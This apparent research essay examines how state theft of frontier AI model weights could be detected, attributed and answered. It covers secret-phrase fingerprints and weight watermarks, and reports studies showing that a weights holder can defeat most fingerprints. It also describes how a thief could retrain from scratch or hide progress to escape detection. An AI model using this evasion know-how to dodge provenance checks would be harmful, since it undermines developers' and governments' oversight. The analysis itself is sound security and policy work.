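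A spy's report could be much stronger evidence of theft than a jump in capability. Suppose a source says that the project is running a stolen American model, and that such a report is 20 times as likely if the claim is true than if it is false. If the odds of theft were 1 to 3 after the jump, the report would raise them to 20 to 3, or 87 per cent. The factor would be much smaller if the source knew only that a powerful new model had arrived. In *Compete for Control*, by the AI Futures Project, American intelligence learns that China's AI has improved enormously but never finds out about the theft behind it.

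The more people who know where the model came from, the more likely it is that one of them is an American informant. On Dean's figures for the end of 2026, 0.75 per cent of the people who hold DeepCent's important secrets are American informants. At that rate, and if informants are spread at random, a group of 20 has a 14 per cent chance of containing at least one, and a group of 200 has a 78 per cent chance. Keeping the group small reduces the risk but leaves fewer engineers to adapt the model. Many more could use it without knowing its origin, as long as it identified itself by a Chinese name.

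An informant who could type questions into the model might be able to identify it, if the developer had prepared for that.

### How a developer could recognise its own model

Banerjee suggests training the model to respond in a particular way to a secret phrase. If the developer can query a suspicious model, it can then enter the phrase and check the response. Banerjee thinks the developer could easily recognise a stolen model if a state published it or sold access to it.

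Recognition of this general kind has worked on a careless copier. In 2024 the makers of Llama3-V released it without crediting the model they had adapted, and withdrew it after outsiders tested its answers. A state that expected such tests would be harder to catch. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) tested ten recent "fingerprints", ways of identifying a model by its answers, against a host that held the weights and wanted to avoid recognition. The host escaped every check on eight of them, 94 per cent of the checks on another and 65 per cent on the last, while the model stayed useful to customers.

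Most designers test their fingerprints under milder conditions. They retrain the marked model a little, as a thief might do for ordinary reasons, and see whether the mark survives. *iSeal* (2025), for example, used a single public collection of instructions for the retraining. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) also included deliberate attacks, and its fingerprint passed all 57 checks (three models under 19 conditions each). But the designers ran these tests themselves, and Nasery and colleagues defeated several schemes whose designers had also claimed robustness.

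A government that accuses a rival state would care even more about false alarms. *The Shape of Ownership* reports none, but it checked only three unmarked models. Three clean results cannot exclude a false-alarm rate as high as 63 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The fingerprint can also pass to a model trained on the marked model's answers, even if whoever collected those answers never used the secret questions. A match might therefore come from distillation, with no theft of weights.

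Habits of speech have the same weakness. In October 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Kimi "thinks" it is Claude. Guancha's *美财长污蔑中国AI模型窃取美国模型* (2026), a Chinese article whose headline calls the accusation a smear, repeated the remark. MeriTalk reported that Bessent had told Fox Business in July that the administration was finding "watermarks" of American models on many Chinese ones, but he did not explain what they were. A model can pick up another's name and manner through distillation, or perhaps just from web pages that quote the other model. Programs that identify models by their style are also limited to choosing from a fixed list, as Nasery and colleagues point out.

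### Marks in the weights

A mark in the weights can distinguish theft from distillation, because a distilled model has its own weights. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, hid a 128-bit message in one layer of a model by making tiny changes to randomly chosen weights. Computing the mark took a tenth of a second. The message can record the time and the data centre or server that the copy came from. If the developer marks each copy differently, a recovered message shows which copy leaked and roughly when, even long after the network records are gone.

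The full message survived further training on 1.2 million tokens, which is very little. The set of examples for DeepSeek's R1 mentioned above was more than 5,000 times as large. Brown and colleagues also did not test what happens if the thief tries to remove the mark.

Other tests need no preparation. Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, compare two weight files directly. In most language models each layer adds a correction to the signal passing through it, and Thakur and Khoury multiply the layer's tables of weights together into a single square table, M. Part of M looks much the same in every trained model, so they subtract that part:

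R = M − (tr(M)/d) × I

Here I is the identity matrix, d is the number of rows in M, and tr(M) is the sum of the numbers on M's diagonal. The remainder, R, is specific to one training run. The score for two models is the average similarity of their remainders across all layers. It is near 1 if the models share an ancestor and near 0 if they don't.

In the main experiments, the score perfectly separated related models from unrelated ones, even after fine-tuning, and classed distilled models as unrelated. The language models in those experiments had about 30 million parameters, but K3 has more than 90,000 times as many. The test also correctly sorted ten larger public models, three related to Meta's LLaMA-2 and seven not. *Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) found similarly clear signs of descent across more than 110 pairs of public models, using a different property of the weights.

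Thakur and Khoury's test works only if both models have the same number of layers and the same width. It also does not show which model came first, so an accused company could reply that the American developer was the one that copied. The developer would need dated records to settle that.

All these methods require some access to the suspect model. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) notes that tests on the weights are in practice limited to models whose weights are already available, while tests on the model's answers need at least a way to send it questions. A thief who runs the model only inside a closed data centre provides neither. The developer would need an informant to enter the secret phrase or bring out part of the file. With a mark like the one Brown and colleagues describe, the single layer that contains it might be enough.

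### What the thief gives up by hiding it

The more widely a thief uses the model, the more people can examine it.

| Use of the stolen model | What outsiders can examine | What could identify the model |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing the weights | The file and its answers | Marks in the weights, tests of descent, the secret phrase |
| Selling access | The answers | The secret phrase, habits of speech |
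| Hacking other countries | The attacks | Very little, beyond greater skill |
| AI research in a closed data centre | Nothing at first | A spy, and later a jump in the thief's own models |

For a state, the most revealing uses of a stolen model are probably not the most valuable, so avoiding them wouldn't be a hard choice. Publishing the model would help the state's competitors and, as Banerjee notes, harm its diplomatic relations. Selling access would probably earn it little. Banerjee sees more value in using the model to speed up the state's own AI research, which is also the least visible use.

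Suppose the stolen model makes research five times as fast, as in Banerjee's GPT-8 example. Three months of secret use would produce 15 months of ordinary progress, 12 more than the thief would have made without the stolen model. The thief could use that progress to train a new model from scratch. Because the new model's weights would not derive from the stolen ones, Thakur and Khoury's test would class the two models as unrelated, and the new one would not contain the message hidden by Brown and colleagues. If the thief had also trained the new model on the stolen one's answers, a fingerprint in those answers might carry over. The victim would then find what looked like evidence of distillation, which American officials already suspect.

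The only remaining clue would be the sudden jump in the thief's capabilities, and the thief can make that look gradual. A company that gained a year from the theft can release models at its old pace and keep the better ones for its own researchers. It would miss out on the customers and prestige the better models would have brought, and it would have to keep more secrets as the gap between its public and private models grew. A state that cares mainly about the race for more advanced AI might accept these drawbacks for a year or two.

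The delay also helps the thief because the developer may have deleted its network records from the time of the theft before a surprisingly good model makes anyone suspicious.

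## From noticing a theft to naming a state

In AI 2027, an alarm alerts OpenBrain to the theft early one morning, the White House soon knows, and within the month the President orders cyberattacks on a Chinese company. This response requires OpenBrain to tell the government, analysts to work out who was responsible, and the President to decide that their answer is certain enough to act on, but the story barely describes these steps.

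### Telling the government

In July 2024, the *New York Times* reported that an intruder had breached OpenAI in 2023 and copied details from an online forum where employees discussed the company's latest technology. The intruder did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told the staff at a meeting in April 2023 and informed the board. They did not tell the public, on the grounds that the intruder had taken nothing about customers or partners. They also did not inform the FBI, because they believed the intruder was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

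OpenAI had therefore decided on its own who the intruder was, and chose not to disclose the intrusion on that basis. The executives may well have been right, but intelligence agencies are much better placed than a company to recognise a foreign service behind a private individual, and they never got the chance. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who then worked at OpenAI and later wrote Situational Awareness, sent the board a memo arguing that the company was doing too little to stop China and other foreign governments from stealing its secrets.

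A developer in the same position today has more legal duties, though few are well suited to theft. California's law covers stolen weights only if someone is hurt. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Companies listed on an American stock exchange must disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, unless the attorney general asks for a delay on national security grounds, but OpenAI was not a listed company in 2023.

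The European Union has the most specific rule. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, explains how to do this and gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights. An American developer could therefore have to report a stolen model to the AI Office, even though no federal law written for AI companies requires it to tell the US government.

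OpenBrain's quick call to the White House is one of the more believable parts of AI 2027. By the time of the theft, officials are already watching the company closely, and it wants their help. A company on worse terms with its government, or about to raise money, might take longer to call.

### How investigators reach a name

*Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2015) describes attribution as a gradual reduction of uncertainty on three levels, and rejects the common idea that investigators either can or cannot solve an attack. Investigators ask how the intruders got in and with what tools, then what the whole operation was for and what preparation it required, and finally who ordered it and why. How far they get depends on their skill, time and resources, on how careful the intruder was, and on how much the government cares. The last point makes the scenarios more plausible, since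 a government that had lost its leading AI model would put far more people on the case than one that had lost some emails.

Technical traces include the network addresses the intruders used, their tools and their working hours. An address rarely identifies the culprit directly. In April 2026 the American cyber agency CISA and its foreign partners warned that Chinese state hackers work through networks of hijacked home and office devices. Bloomberg Government's *US Cyber Agency Warns About China Threats in Compromised Devices* (2026) quotes the warning that such networks let the hackers connect in a "low-cost, low-risk, deniable way". One of these networks had infected more than 200,000 devices. Investigators get further when intruders are careless, for example by using the same server for two operations.

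An investigator who correctly identifies the thief may have identified only a contractor. In August 2026, the NSA and the FBI publicly warned about a Chinese hacking group called QTFY (NSA, 2026). The group worked for a company in Nanjing, according to *Dark models*, an essay by an analyst at the Institute for Security and Technology (Kang Lee, 2026). The company's clients included China's Ministry of State Security and its army. An investigator who had traced an intrusion to the company would still have needed its client list to connect the intrusion to the state. QTFY had been operating since May 2018, more than eight years before the public warning, although the agencies may have known about the group for much of that time.

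Spies and intercepted messages can greatly shorten this process. When hackers wrecked Sony Pictures' computers in November 2014, the FBI named North Korea less than four weeks later. It published a few technical similarities to earlier North Korean attacks, which many outside experts found unconvincing. The following January, the *New York Times* reported that the NSA had broken into North Korean networks years before, and that evidence from this had helped persuade President Obama that North Korea was responsible. The government had better evidence than it could publish without helping North Korea find the NSA's way in.

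Rid and Buchanan discuss the same trade-off. Publishing details makes an accusation more credible, but the accuser can lose a source. The trade-off would be especially hard after the theft of a model. If an informant inside DeepCent reported that the company was running Agent-2, the President could be nearly certain of China's guilt, but publishing the reason could get the informant killed. If the President kept it secret, allies and the public would have to trust the accusation without seeing the evidence.

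Motive helps investigators choose among suspects, but an intruder can exploit this by planting evidence that points to someone else with a motive. In February 2018, malicious software disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea. North Korea was an obvious suspect, and parts of the program resembled the work of North Korean hackers. Researchers at the security firm Kaspersky then found that someone had forged one of the clearest links to North Korea. In October 2020, American prosecutors charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack.

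Someone stealing a model could leave similar false clues on the developer's network, but those clues would not discredit a spy who had seen the model running in the thief's own data centre. False clues therefore work best for a state with few leaks of its own, and they may only need to work for a few months.

### The distillation accusations of 2026

The closest current case is distillation. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* reports that in 2024 Microsoft researchers noticed people who appeared to be connected with DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's service. In January 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's lead AI official, spoke of "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. More detailed accusations followed in February 2026. OpenAI sent a House committee a memo accusing Chinese companies, including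 DeepSeek, of distillation, according to Mahmood's written testimony to the same committee. Later that month Anthropic publicly named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax.

Anthropic said it had "high confidence" in the three names. According to SecurityBrief Asia, the company cited matching network addresses, data attached to the requests and signs in the infrastructure, and other companies had seen the same actors on their own systems. Investigators are fairly well placed in a case like this because distillers have to keep coming back to the victim's service, whereas a thief who copies a file once leaves much less evidence to compare.

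The government moved more slowly. In April, with President Trump about to visit Beijing, Michael Kratsios of the White House accused China in general terms, Axios reported. The State Department named the same three companies in a cable telling its diplomats to raise the matter with foreign governments, according to TechRadar. On 8 September the NSA, CISA and FBI published their advisory, which added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. That was 197 days after Anthropic's announcement and about 21 months after the earliest distillation the agencies describe. Outsiders can't tell how much of that time the government spent gathering evidence and how much it spent deciding whether to make it public.

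The agencies accuse the companies firmly and the Chinese state cautiously. They write that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a much weaker charge than saying Beijing ordered or paid for the campaigns. Beijing could hardly have been unaware after Anthropic's announcement in February, so the phrase is informative only about the period before that. American intelligence agencies normally use "likely" to mean a probability of 55 to 80 per cent. If the advisory follows that usage, the agencies see at least a one in five chance that Beijing did not know. The chance that it directed the campaigns can't be higher than the chance that it knew of them, and may be far lower.

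The advisory is unusually detailed for a public accusation, so critics can check some of its claims. The agencies write that between late 2024 and mid-2025 DeepSeek drew on a dozen American models to train R1 and V3. These include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which both came out more than six months after R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but they don't say so. Their list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, an OpenAI model that anyone may download and use. These slips don't clear either company, but they show that publishing details can give the accused an easy reply.

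China did not use it. The commerce ministry called the claims groundless, described distillation as "a common practice" and threatened "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies, according to AP's *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation*. The foreign ministry credited China's progress to self-reliance. The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* notes that neither the foreign ministry nor, as far as anyone knew, the companies answered the specific allegations. The commerce ministry had responded similarly in July to the accusations about Moonshot's Kimi K3. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question* notes that it denied the distillation while arguing that everyone does it. A government accused of stealing weights could deny the theft, but it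 could not argue that everyone does it.

Washington has done little to punish the companies. The usual tool would be the Entity List, which bars American firms from selling controlled technology to a listed company without a licence. To list a company, officials need only "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that it has acted against American interests or might do so. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that a government panel approved listing DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms in 2025, but that the administration had still not listed them in June 2026 because it feared friction with Beijing. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found that, as of October 2026, the administration had listed nobody for distillation.

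In November the Commerce Department added a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba to its export blacklist, but for the suspected diversion of chips to China, according to *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). Z.AI had been on the list since January 2025 for helping China's military, and it still allegedly engaged in distillation.

A House committee has passed a bill that would have the government publish a list of those who distil American models without permission. Critics cited by the Taiwanese outlet Sun Media say the bill's standard of evidence is too weak and might let the government rely on what AI companies tell it. They want a public summary of the evidence behind each accusation.

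The companies continued after being named. In February, Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges by three companies. From May to July, it attributed more than 151 million to Alibaba and 23 million to Moonshot, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). DeepSeek's count rose from about 150,000 in the February figures to 12.1 million in two weeks of July. Some of the increase may reflect better detection.

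Technical defences seem to have worked better. In October Anthropic reported that new safeguards left distillers with 90 to 99 per cent less data to collect. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter as saying that by November Z.AI was behind schedule with its next large model, partly because of such safeguards. A developer can block a suspicious customer without knowing which government, if any, is behind the account. Blocking doesn't help once somebody has copied the model's weights, because better defences protect only the next model.

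### The W88 warhead

The distillers were at least still active when investigators looked for them. In the W88 case, the theft was years old.

The W88 is a compact American nuclear warhead carried by submarine missiles. In 1995 a Chinese man approached the CIA with a pile of documents, including a secret Chinese paper from 1988 that contained details of the W88's design. The CIA later decided that Chinese intelligence had sent him. Nobody has established why China would reveal its own success. Without the paper, the Americans' only evidence would have been Chinese nuclear tests, which had already made some analysts suspicious, just as a sudden jump by a rival AI developer might.

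The Chinese paper made it fairly clear which country had the information, but not who had supplied it. An Energy Department inquiry concentrated on the Los Alamos laboratory, where the warhead had been designed, and made Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born scientist there, its main suspect. The FBI investigated Lee for about three years, starting in 1996. A Justice Department review later concluded that the inquiry had been badly flawed. The details in the paper were also available at other laboratories, in the armed forces and at their contractors, so the leak need not have come from Los Alamos.

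Lee lost his job in March 1999, two days after a newspaper report about the case, and later spent nine months in jail, mostly in solitary confinement. Prosecutors never charged him with giving secrets to China. He pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling classified information, for copying weapons data onto tapes, and the judge apologised for the government's treatment of him. In 2006 the government and five news organisations paid him more than $1.6 million to settle a lawsuit over leaks about him. No court has convicted anyone of passing on the W88 design.

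Investigators of a stolen model could make the same mistake by assuming the copy came from the developer's own staff. Cloud companies and outside testers may also have had access, and after several years the records that could clear a suspect might be gone. Dismissing the wrong employee would also leave the real source in place. Something like this happens in AI 2027, where one spy remains after OpenBrain's dismissals.

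### How sure is sure enough?

A government that retaliates against the wrong state leaves the thief unpunished and starts a conflict with a country that did nothing. Let *p* be the probability that the suspected state is guilty, B the benefit of retaliating if it is, and C the cost of retaliating if it isn't. Retaliation is worth it when

pB > (1 − p)C

or, rearranged,

p > C / (B + C)

Suppose the President is considering a cyberattack on China's main AI data centre after a theft. If China was the thief, the attack does 6 units of good, because it slows the use of the stolen model and discourages the next theft. If another country was the thief, the attack does 14 units of harm. The President should attack only if the probability that China was the thief is at least 14/(14 + 6), or 70 per cent.

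Ten days after the theft, investigators have found signs of a skilled state service and estimate a 60 per cent chance that it was China's. An attack would have an expected value of 0.6 × 6 − 0.4 × 14 = −2, so the President waits. A month later, an intercepted message raises the estimate to 85 per cent, and the expected value of the same attack rises to 0.85 × 6 − 0.15 × 14 = 3.

But waiting can also make the attack less valuable. If by then China had already used the model to train a better one, hitting its data centre might be worth only 2 units. The threshold would rise to 14/16, or 87.5 per cent, and even the intercepted message would not be enough to meet it. Investigators can therefore become more certain every week without ever being certain enough to justify the attack.

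Milder responses need less certainty. If export controls would also gain 6 units if China were guilty but lose only 2 if it were innocent, a probability of 25 per cent would be enough. This is consistent with *Arms Race*, in which the United States prepares export controls and more spying soon after the theft but leaves its large cyberattack until 2028. The word "likely" is too imprecise to show whether the President's 70 per cent threshold has been met, because it usually means anything from 55 to 80 per cent. In the advisory, it also refers only to what Beijing knew.

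### When better evidence weakens deterrence

The rule takes the thief's behaviour as given, but a thief will also consider how sure the victim is likely to be. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models this problem mathematically, with several states that might attack one defender. At most one of them gets an opportunity, and it attacks if it has enough to gain. The defender then receives a signal that may point to the right state, the wrong one or nobody. The defender may also miss an attack or receive a false alarm. It uses Bayes' rule to calculate each state's probability of guilt, and retaliates against any state whose probability is above a threshold like the one in the previous example.

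Each state weighs its gain from attacking against how much attacking would raise its risk of punishment, so a state that expects to be blamed whether or not it attacks has little reason to hold back.

One consequence is that one country's aggression encourages another's. Suppose that China and Russia are equally likely to steal a model, and that the evidence found after a theft is three times as likely if China did it. The probability that China is guilty is then 75 per cent, enough for a President who requires 70 per cent before punishing a country. If Russia becomes twice as likely as China to attempt such thefts, the same evidence gives odds of 3 to 2, or 60 per cent, and China escapes punishment. China now has less to fear and may steal more as well. AI 2027, in which both countries try to steal Agent-2, does not address this problem.

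Better intelligence can make deterrence stronger or weaker, depending on what improves.

| Change in the defender's intelligence | Effect on deterrence |
|---|---|
| It detects more attacks, and attackers are as easy to identify as before | Stronger |
| It has fewer false alarms | Stronger |
| It says "unknown" where it used to name the wrong state | Stronger |
| It detects more attacks whose author is hard to identify | Can be weaker |
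| It becomes more certain about some attacks and less about others | Can be weaker |

The last row is the most surprising. Suppose 100 thefts all leave the same evidence, China committed 75 of them, and the President's threshold is again 70 per cent. The President retaliates against China every time. Now a new forensic method proves China's guilt in 30 of the cases and finds nothing in the other 70. China committed 45 of those 70, or 64 per cent, so the President no longer retaliates for them. China now faces retaliation for 30 of its thefts instead of all 75, which makes stealing more attractive even though the President's individual decisions have improved.

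The fourth row is similar. If a developer starts to catch quiet thefts that it used to miss, and these leave the same vague traces whoever commits them, such traces may become weaker evidence against any one state. The defender would then have reduced covert theft but made deniable theft easier.

A defender can do better by committing in advance to retaliate at a set level of confidence, for example 60 per cent, provided that others believe it. But Baliga and colleagues find that it should not commit to retaliating more after every signal. If a signal is about as common without an attack as with one, punishing states for it gives them no reason not to attack.

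Their model fits ordinary cyberattacks better than it fits the theft of a leading AI model. Russia and China break into government networks often enough for a defender to estimate how frequently each does it, but the defender has no record of weight thefts from which to estimate how often either country would try to steal a model.

### Attackers whose AI leaves no record

Kang Lee argues that AI is making Chinese cyberattacks harder to trace. Hackers who use an American company's model leave a record with that company. In its *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026), Anthropic describes operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and says it shared intelligence with the authorities where appropriate. Lee says the makers of Chinese models do not report such misuse. Several of these models are also free to download and can be run on private computers, where no outside company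 monitors their use.

Lee's main example is an attack on Taiwan in July 2026. Over four days, a tool running up to eight AI agents mapped 21 government systems, broke into at least 85 accounts and copied more than 2,500 personnel records. The Israeli security firm Dream, which described the attack, could not determine which model the agents had used. Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed the intrusion but did not name a culprit.

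AI may also remove some of the habits investigators use to recognise a group. Hackers used to reuse their programs because writing new ones took time. Lawfare reports that a group called SilkParasite has used AI to write new programs faster and now produces more families of malicious software, which makes both discovery and attribution harder.

Lee's own evidence limits the argument, however. The Taiwanese firm TeamT5 found that Chinese groups had more than doubled their attacks after handing part of the work to DeepSeek and other open models, yet it still identified the groups as connected to the state. Somebody also has to choose the targets, pay for the servers and deliver the results. QTFY's scanning system reported to a few central web domains, which the Justice Department seized. Losing the model developer as a witness makes an investigation harder, but most investigations never had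 such a witness.

The number of possible thieves may matter more for stolen models. Few states could now take the weights from a well-protected developer, which is one of the best reasons to expect a quick attribution. If capable AI let a dozen more states or criminal groups attempt it, investigators could no longer infer from skill alone that China was responsible. Baliga and colleagues' reasoning implies that each new suspect would also make the old ones a little harder to punish.

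## How escalation changes when the theft is hidden

A government cannot retaliate for a theft it does not know about. If nobody had noticed the theft of Agent-2 in AI 2027, the United States would not have had its stated reason for responding. It would still have been China's rival, and DeepCent would still have had its copy of the model.

Suppose the Agent-1 monitor misses the transfer in February 2027, nobody at OpenBrain later finds it in the records, and everything else starts out as the AI Futures Project wrote it.

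### What depends on the alarm

Five later events in the story follow from the discovery, some more directly than others.

| Event in AI 2027 | If nobody notices the theft |
|---|---|
| Military and intelligence staff join OpenBrain's security team (February) | Comes later, after some other shock |
| OpenBrain closes most of its fast outside connections (by May) | Comes later |
| The President orders cyberattacks on DeepCent (February) | The retaliation disappears, but covert sabotage continues |
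| Both sides move forces around Taiwan (February) | Disappears, though a quarrel over chips could bring it back |
| OpenBrain's staff need security clearances (May) | Happens anyway |

The clearances depend least on the theft. Before China stole anything, officials had seen how well Agent-2 could hack, and the President had added security requirements to OpenBrain's defence contract. By May the President's advisers agree that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can, is probably imminent. They want the clearances mainly to protect algorithmic secrets.

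Government staff could arrive for other reasons too. In *Compete for Control*, an AI's faulty software update kills four hospital patients, and the White House responds by sending more federal staff to all three leading companies. By August in *AI 2027*, the speed of AI research has alarmed officials enough that they order wiretaps and further cuts to OpenBrain's internet connections, even without such an accident.

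A delay in closing those connections could matter most. In Dean's scenario, OpenBrain moves to SL4 because of the theft. If the theft stayed hidden, Agent-3 might remain exposed for months through the same connections used to steal Agent-2, and the Chinese planners would have a second chance. Discovering the theft would not guarantee a thorough repair, however. Dean's ten security professionals gave only a 32.8 per cent chance that, if Washington learned China had stolen a model with a perfect score on a hacking test, the government would intervene urgently enough to reach SL5 within six months.

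Sabotage begins before the theft. Dean expects both countries to make minor attempts to corrupt each other's training data in 2026. American sabotage reduces the speed-up that DeepCent gets from its AI by an estimated 2 per cent at the end of 2026, 3 per cent in April 2027, 10 per cent in August and 40 per cent in December. Most of that rise comes late in 2027, when American AIs become far better at hacking. But Dean writes that the attacks grow "especially after" the theft, so if the theft went undiscovered, they would probably grow more slowly and stay covert for longer.

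A hidden theft would remove the reason for February's military moves around Taiwan, but there would still be a risk of conflict over the island. Chinese officials had already discussed a blockade or an invasion in mid-2026, before any weights were stolen. In August 2027 the Taiwanese company TSMC still makes more than 80 per cent of American AI chips, and Chinese hawks want to act because they think China is losing. A successful secret theft might weaken their case for acting for a while.

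For at least three months, the United States would therefore be calmer and less well protected than in the original story. What happened next would depend on what Washington learned. It might never find out about the theft, might see China's progress without knowing the cause, might know from the start and keep quiet, or might find out months later. The four accounts below are inferences from the scenario's premises, not forecasts.

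### Washington never finds out

Before the theft, DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain, and if the theft stays hidden, Washington has no reason to revise that estimate. Beijing knows that the gap is now two or three months, or less if it has also copied Agent-3. It would probably keep quiet, use the model for research and try to steal the next one. Washington would think its lead was safe, so it would feel little pressure to negotiate and would concede little if it did.

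Bargaining between the United States and China could start a crisis. The political scientist James Fearon argued in 1995 that states sometimes fight because one of them knows something about its own strength that the other does not. Suppose the two countries are dividing something worth 100 points, such as control over the supply of AI chips, and a confrontation would leave each of them 10 points worse off. Washington thinks it has an 80 per cent chance of winning a confrontation. It therefore thinks China can expect 10 points from refusing a deal (a 20 per cent chance of 100 points, minus 10), so it offers China 15.

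But with the stolen model, China has cut the American chance to 55 per cent. It can expect 45 − 10 = 35 points from a confrontation, so it refuses Washington's offer. Washington can then expect only 55 − 10 = 45 points from the confrontation. If it had known the real odds, it could have offered China 40 and kept 60. China could correct the mistake by showing how strong it is, but it would then have to explain how it became so strong.

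Beijing can also misjudge what Washington knows. If an unusually damaging act of sabotage hit DeepCent in April, Chinese leaders might take it for revenge, conclude that the Americans had discovered the theft, and prepare for worse attacks. The Americans would not know why China was reacting so strongly.

The AI Futures Project's *Compete for Control* gives a milder example of the same ignorance. In late October, Washington seriously considers a joint pause in AI development with China so that neither country builds a misaligned superintelligence. Washington does not know that DeepCent is already using versions of the stolen Agent-4 throughout its research.

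American intelligence underestimated a thief in this way after the Second World War. In October 1946, its analysts expected the first Soviet atomic bomb between 1950 and 1953 (Steury, 2005, *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*). Later estimates were closer to the end of that range. A report from 24 August 1949 still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date, and the Soviet Union exploded its first bomb five days later.

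In *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, a report from those years, the analysts wrote that they still had to project Soviet progress from the experience of the United States, Britain and Canada, which had built the bomb without a stolen design.

Washington had known since 1945 that Soviet agents had got into the bomb project. But Steury writes that the analysts thought a shortage of high-grade uranium ore cancelled out whatever the Soviets had gained by spying. They kept to their old figures for Soviet ore even though a chemical works in East Germany was producing 30 tons of very pure calcium a month for the Soviet Union, enough to make as much as 60 tons of uranium metal a month. The whole United States made only three to five tons of calcium a year. An analyst in 2027 could make a similar mistake by assuming that China has too few chips for a stolen model to matter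 much.

The CIA itself blamed missing information. In March 1950 its officials drafted a letter to the FBI about Klaus Fuchs, a German-born British physicist who had worked on the bomb and passed its secrets to Moscow. They wrote that the agency would have substantially changed its July 1949 estimate if it had known how much Fuchs had given away (CIA, *Procurement from FBI of Counterespionage Information Having Positive Intelligence Value*, 1950). The CIA had a motive to say this, because it was explaining an embarrassing failure and asking the FBI to share more. Its analysts' confidence in the uranium shortage suggests that they might have changed the estimate less than the officials claimed.

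Stalin, meanwhile, knew how close the Soviet bomb was. Haynes and Klehr (2017), in *Venona*, argue that this knowledge made him bolder in the early disputes of the Cold War. They also doubt that he would have approved North Korea's invasion of the South in 1950 without the bomb. The Korean example is weaker evidence about hidden thefts, because Washington knew about the Soviet bomb by 1950. Stalin also had other reasons for confidence, including the Communist victory in China and the withdrawal of American troops from South Korea.

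### Washington sees the progress but not the theft

If American intelligence learned in June 2027 that DeepCent was only two months behind, Washington would know roughly how strong China was, but not how it had caught up. Beijing might not realise that Washington had noticed anything.

How Washington explains China's progress will shape what it expects next. If China closed most of the gap by stealing a model, it cannot repeat the gain without another theft, and the obvious response is better security. But if Chinese researchers cut the gap from six months to two between February and June through their own work, they are gaining a month every month and will catch up in August. A President who wrongly believed this would think the US had only eight weeks to act, so sabotage, or even an attack on China's data centres, could seem more urgent than it would to a President who knew about the theft.

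If the theft stayed hidden, the President would know of no crime to punish and face no public demand for punishment. In *Compete for Control*, the United States reacts hastily but domestically, by forcing the transfer of OpenBrain's computing power to a competitor.

An accusation based on a guess could still cause a crisis. If officials suspected theft and said so publicly, China would deny it, and the President would have to produce evidence, back down or act without proof.

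The Soviet test of August 1949 surprised President Truman in a similar way. Within days, an American weather plane on a routine flight from Japan to Alaska collected radioactive traces of the explosion. A few weeks later, the CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, told members of Congress "I don't think we were taken by surprise", arguing that the estimate had been only a few months off. Burr's *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949* reports that not all of them accepted this. The White House announced the test on 23 September to forestall Soviet boasting. According to the History News Network, the announcement evidently shocked Moscow, which did not know that the Americans could detect a nuclear explosion from so far away.

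Truman responded to the Soviet test by ordering work on the hydrogen bomb to go ahead in January 1950, without threatening the Soviet Union. The United States already had well over a hundred atomic bombs, so one Soviet explosion did not force him to act within weeks. In AI 2027, defence officials wonder by August whether a six-month lead in AI might be enough to leave an opponent "blind and defenseless". Officials who believed that would find it harder to be patient than Truman did.

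### Washington knows and keeps quiet

In this version the alarm works, but the President tells only a few officials. Beijing believes the theft went unnoticed, or at least cannot be sure it was noticed. Washington knows how far its lead has shrunk, and it can prepare without a public quarrel and watch what the thieves do next.

The United States used such knowledge against the Soviet Union in the 1980s. The KGB had set up a unit in 1970 to collect Western technology. A few American officials suspected a large operation because of how Soviet visitors behaved. One visitor had put adhesive on his shoes to pick up metal samples at Boeing. Weiss, in *The Farewell Dossier*, recalls that other officials dismissed the idea for lack of evidence. Proof came in 1981 from Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB officer working for French intelligence under the name Farewell. The 4,000 documents he had supplied showed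 that the unit had obtained between two-thirds and three-quarters of what it sought.

In January 1982 Weiss, who worked on the National Security Council staff, proposed that the CIA feed the KGB altered versions of the products it wanted, which would look genuine but fail later. By Weiss's account, the KGB acquired faulty computer chips that went into military equipment and flawed turbines for a gas pipeline. Weiss reasoned that the plan would succeed even if Moscow discovered it, because the Soviets would then distrust everything they had stolen. Western governments eventually expelled or exposed about 200 Soviet officers and their sources, and the unit's operations in Europe collapsed.

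Weiss called the operation a great success that the Soviets never detected, but it was his own idea. The expulsions are better documented. France alone expelled 47 Soviet officials in April 1983, when the West had known of the theft for almost two years and had chosen when to act on it.

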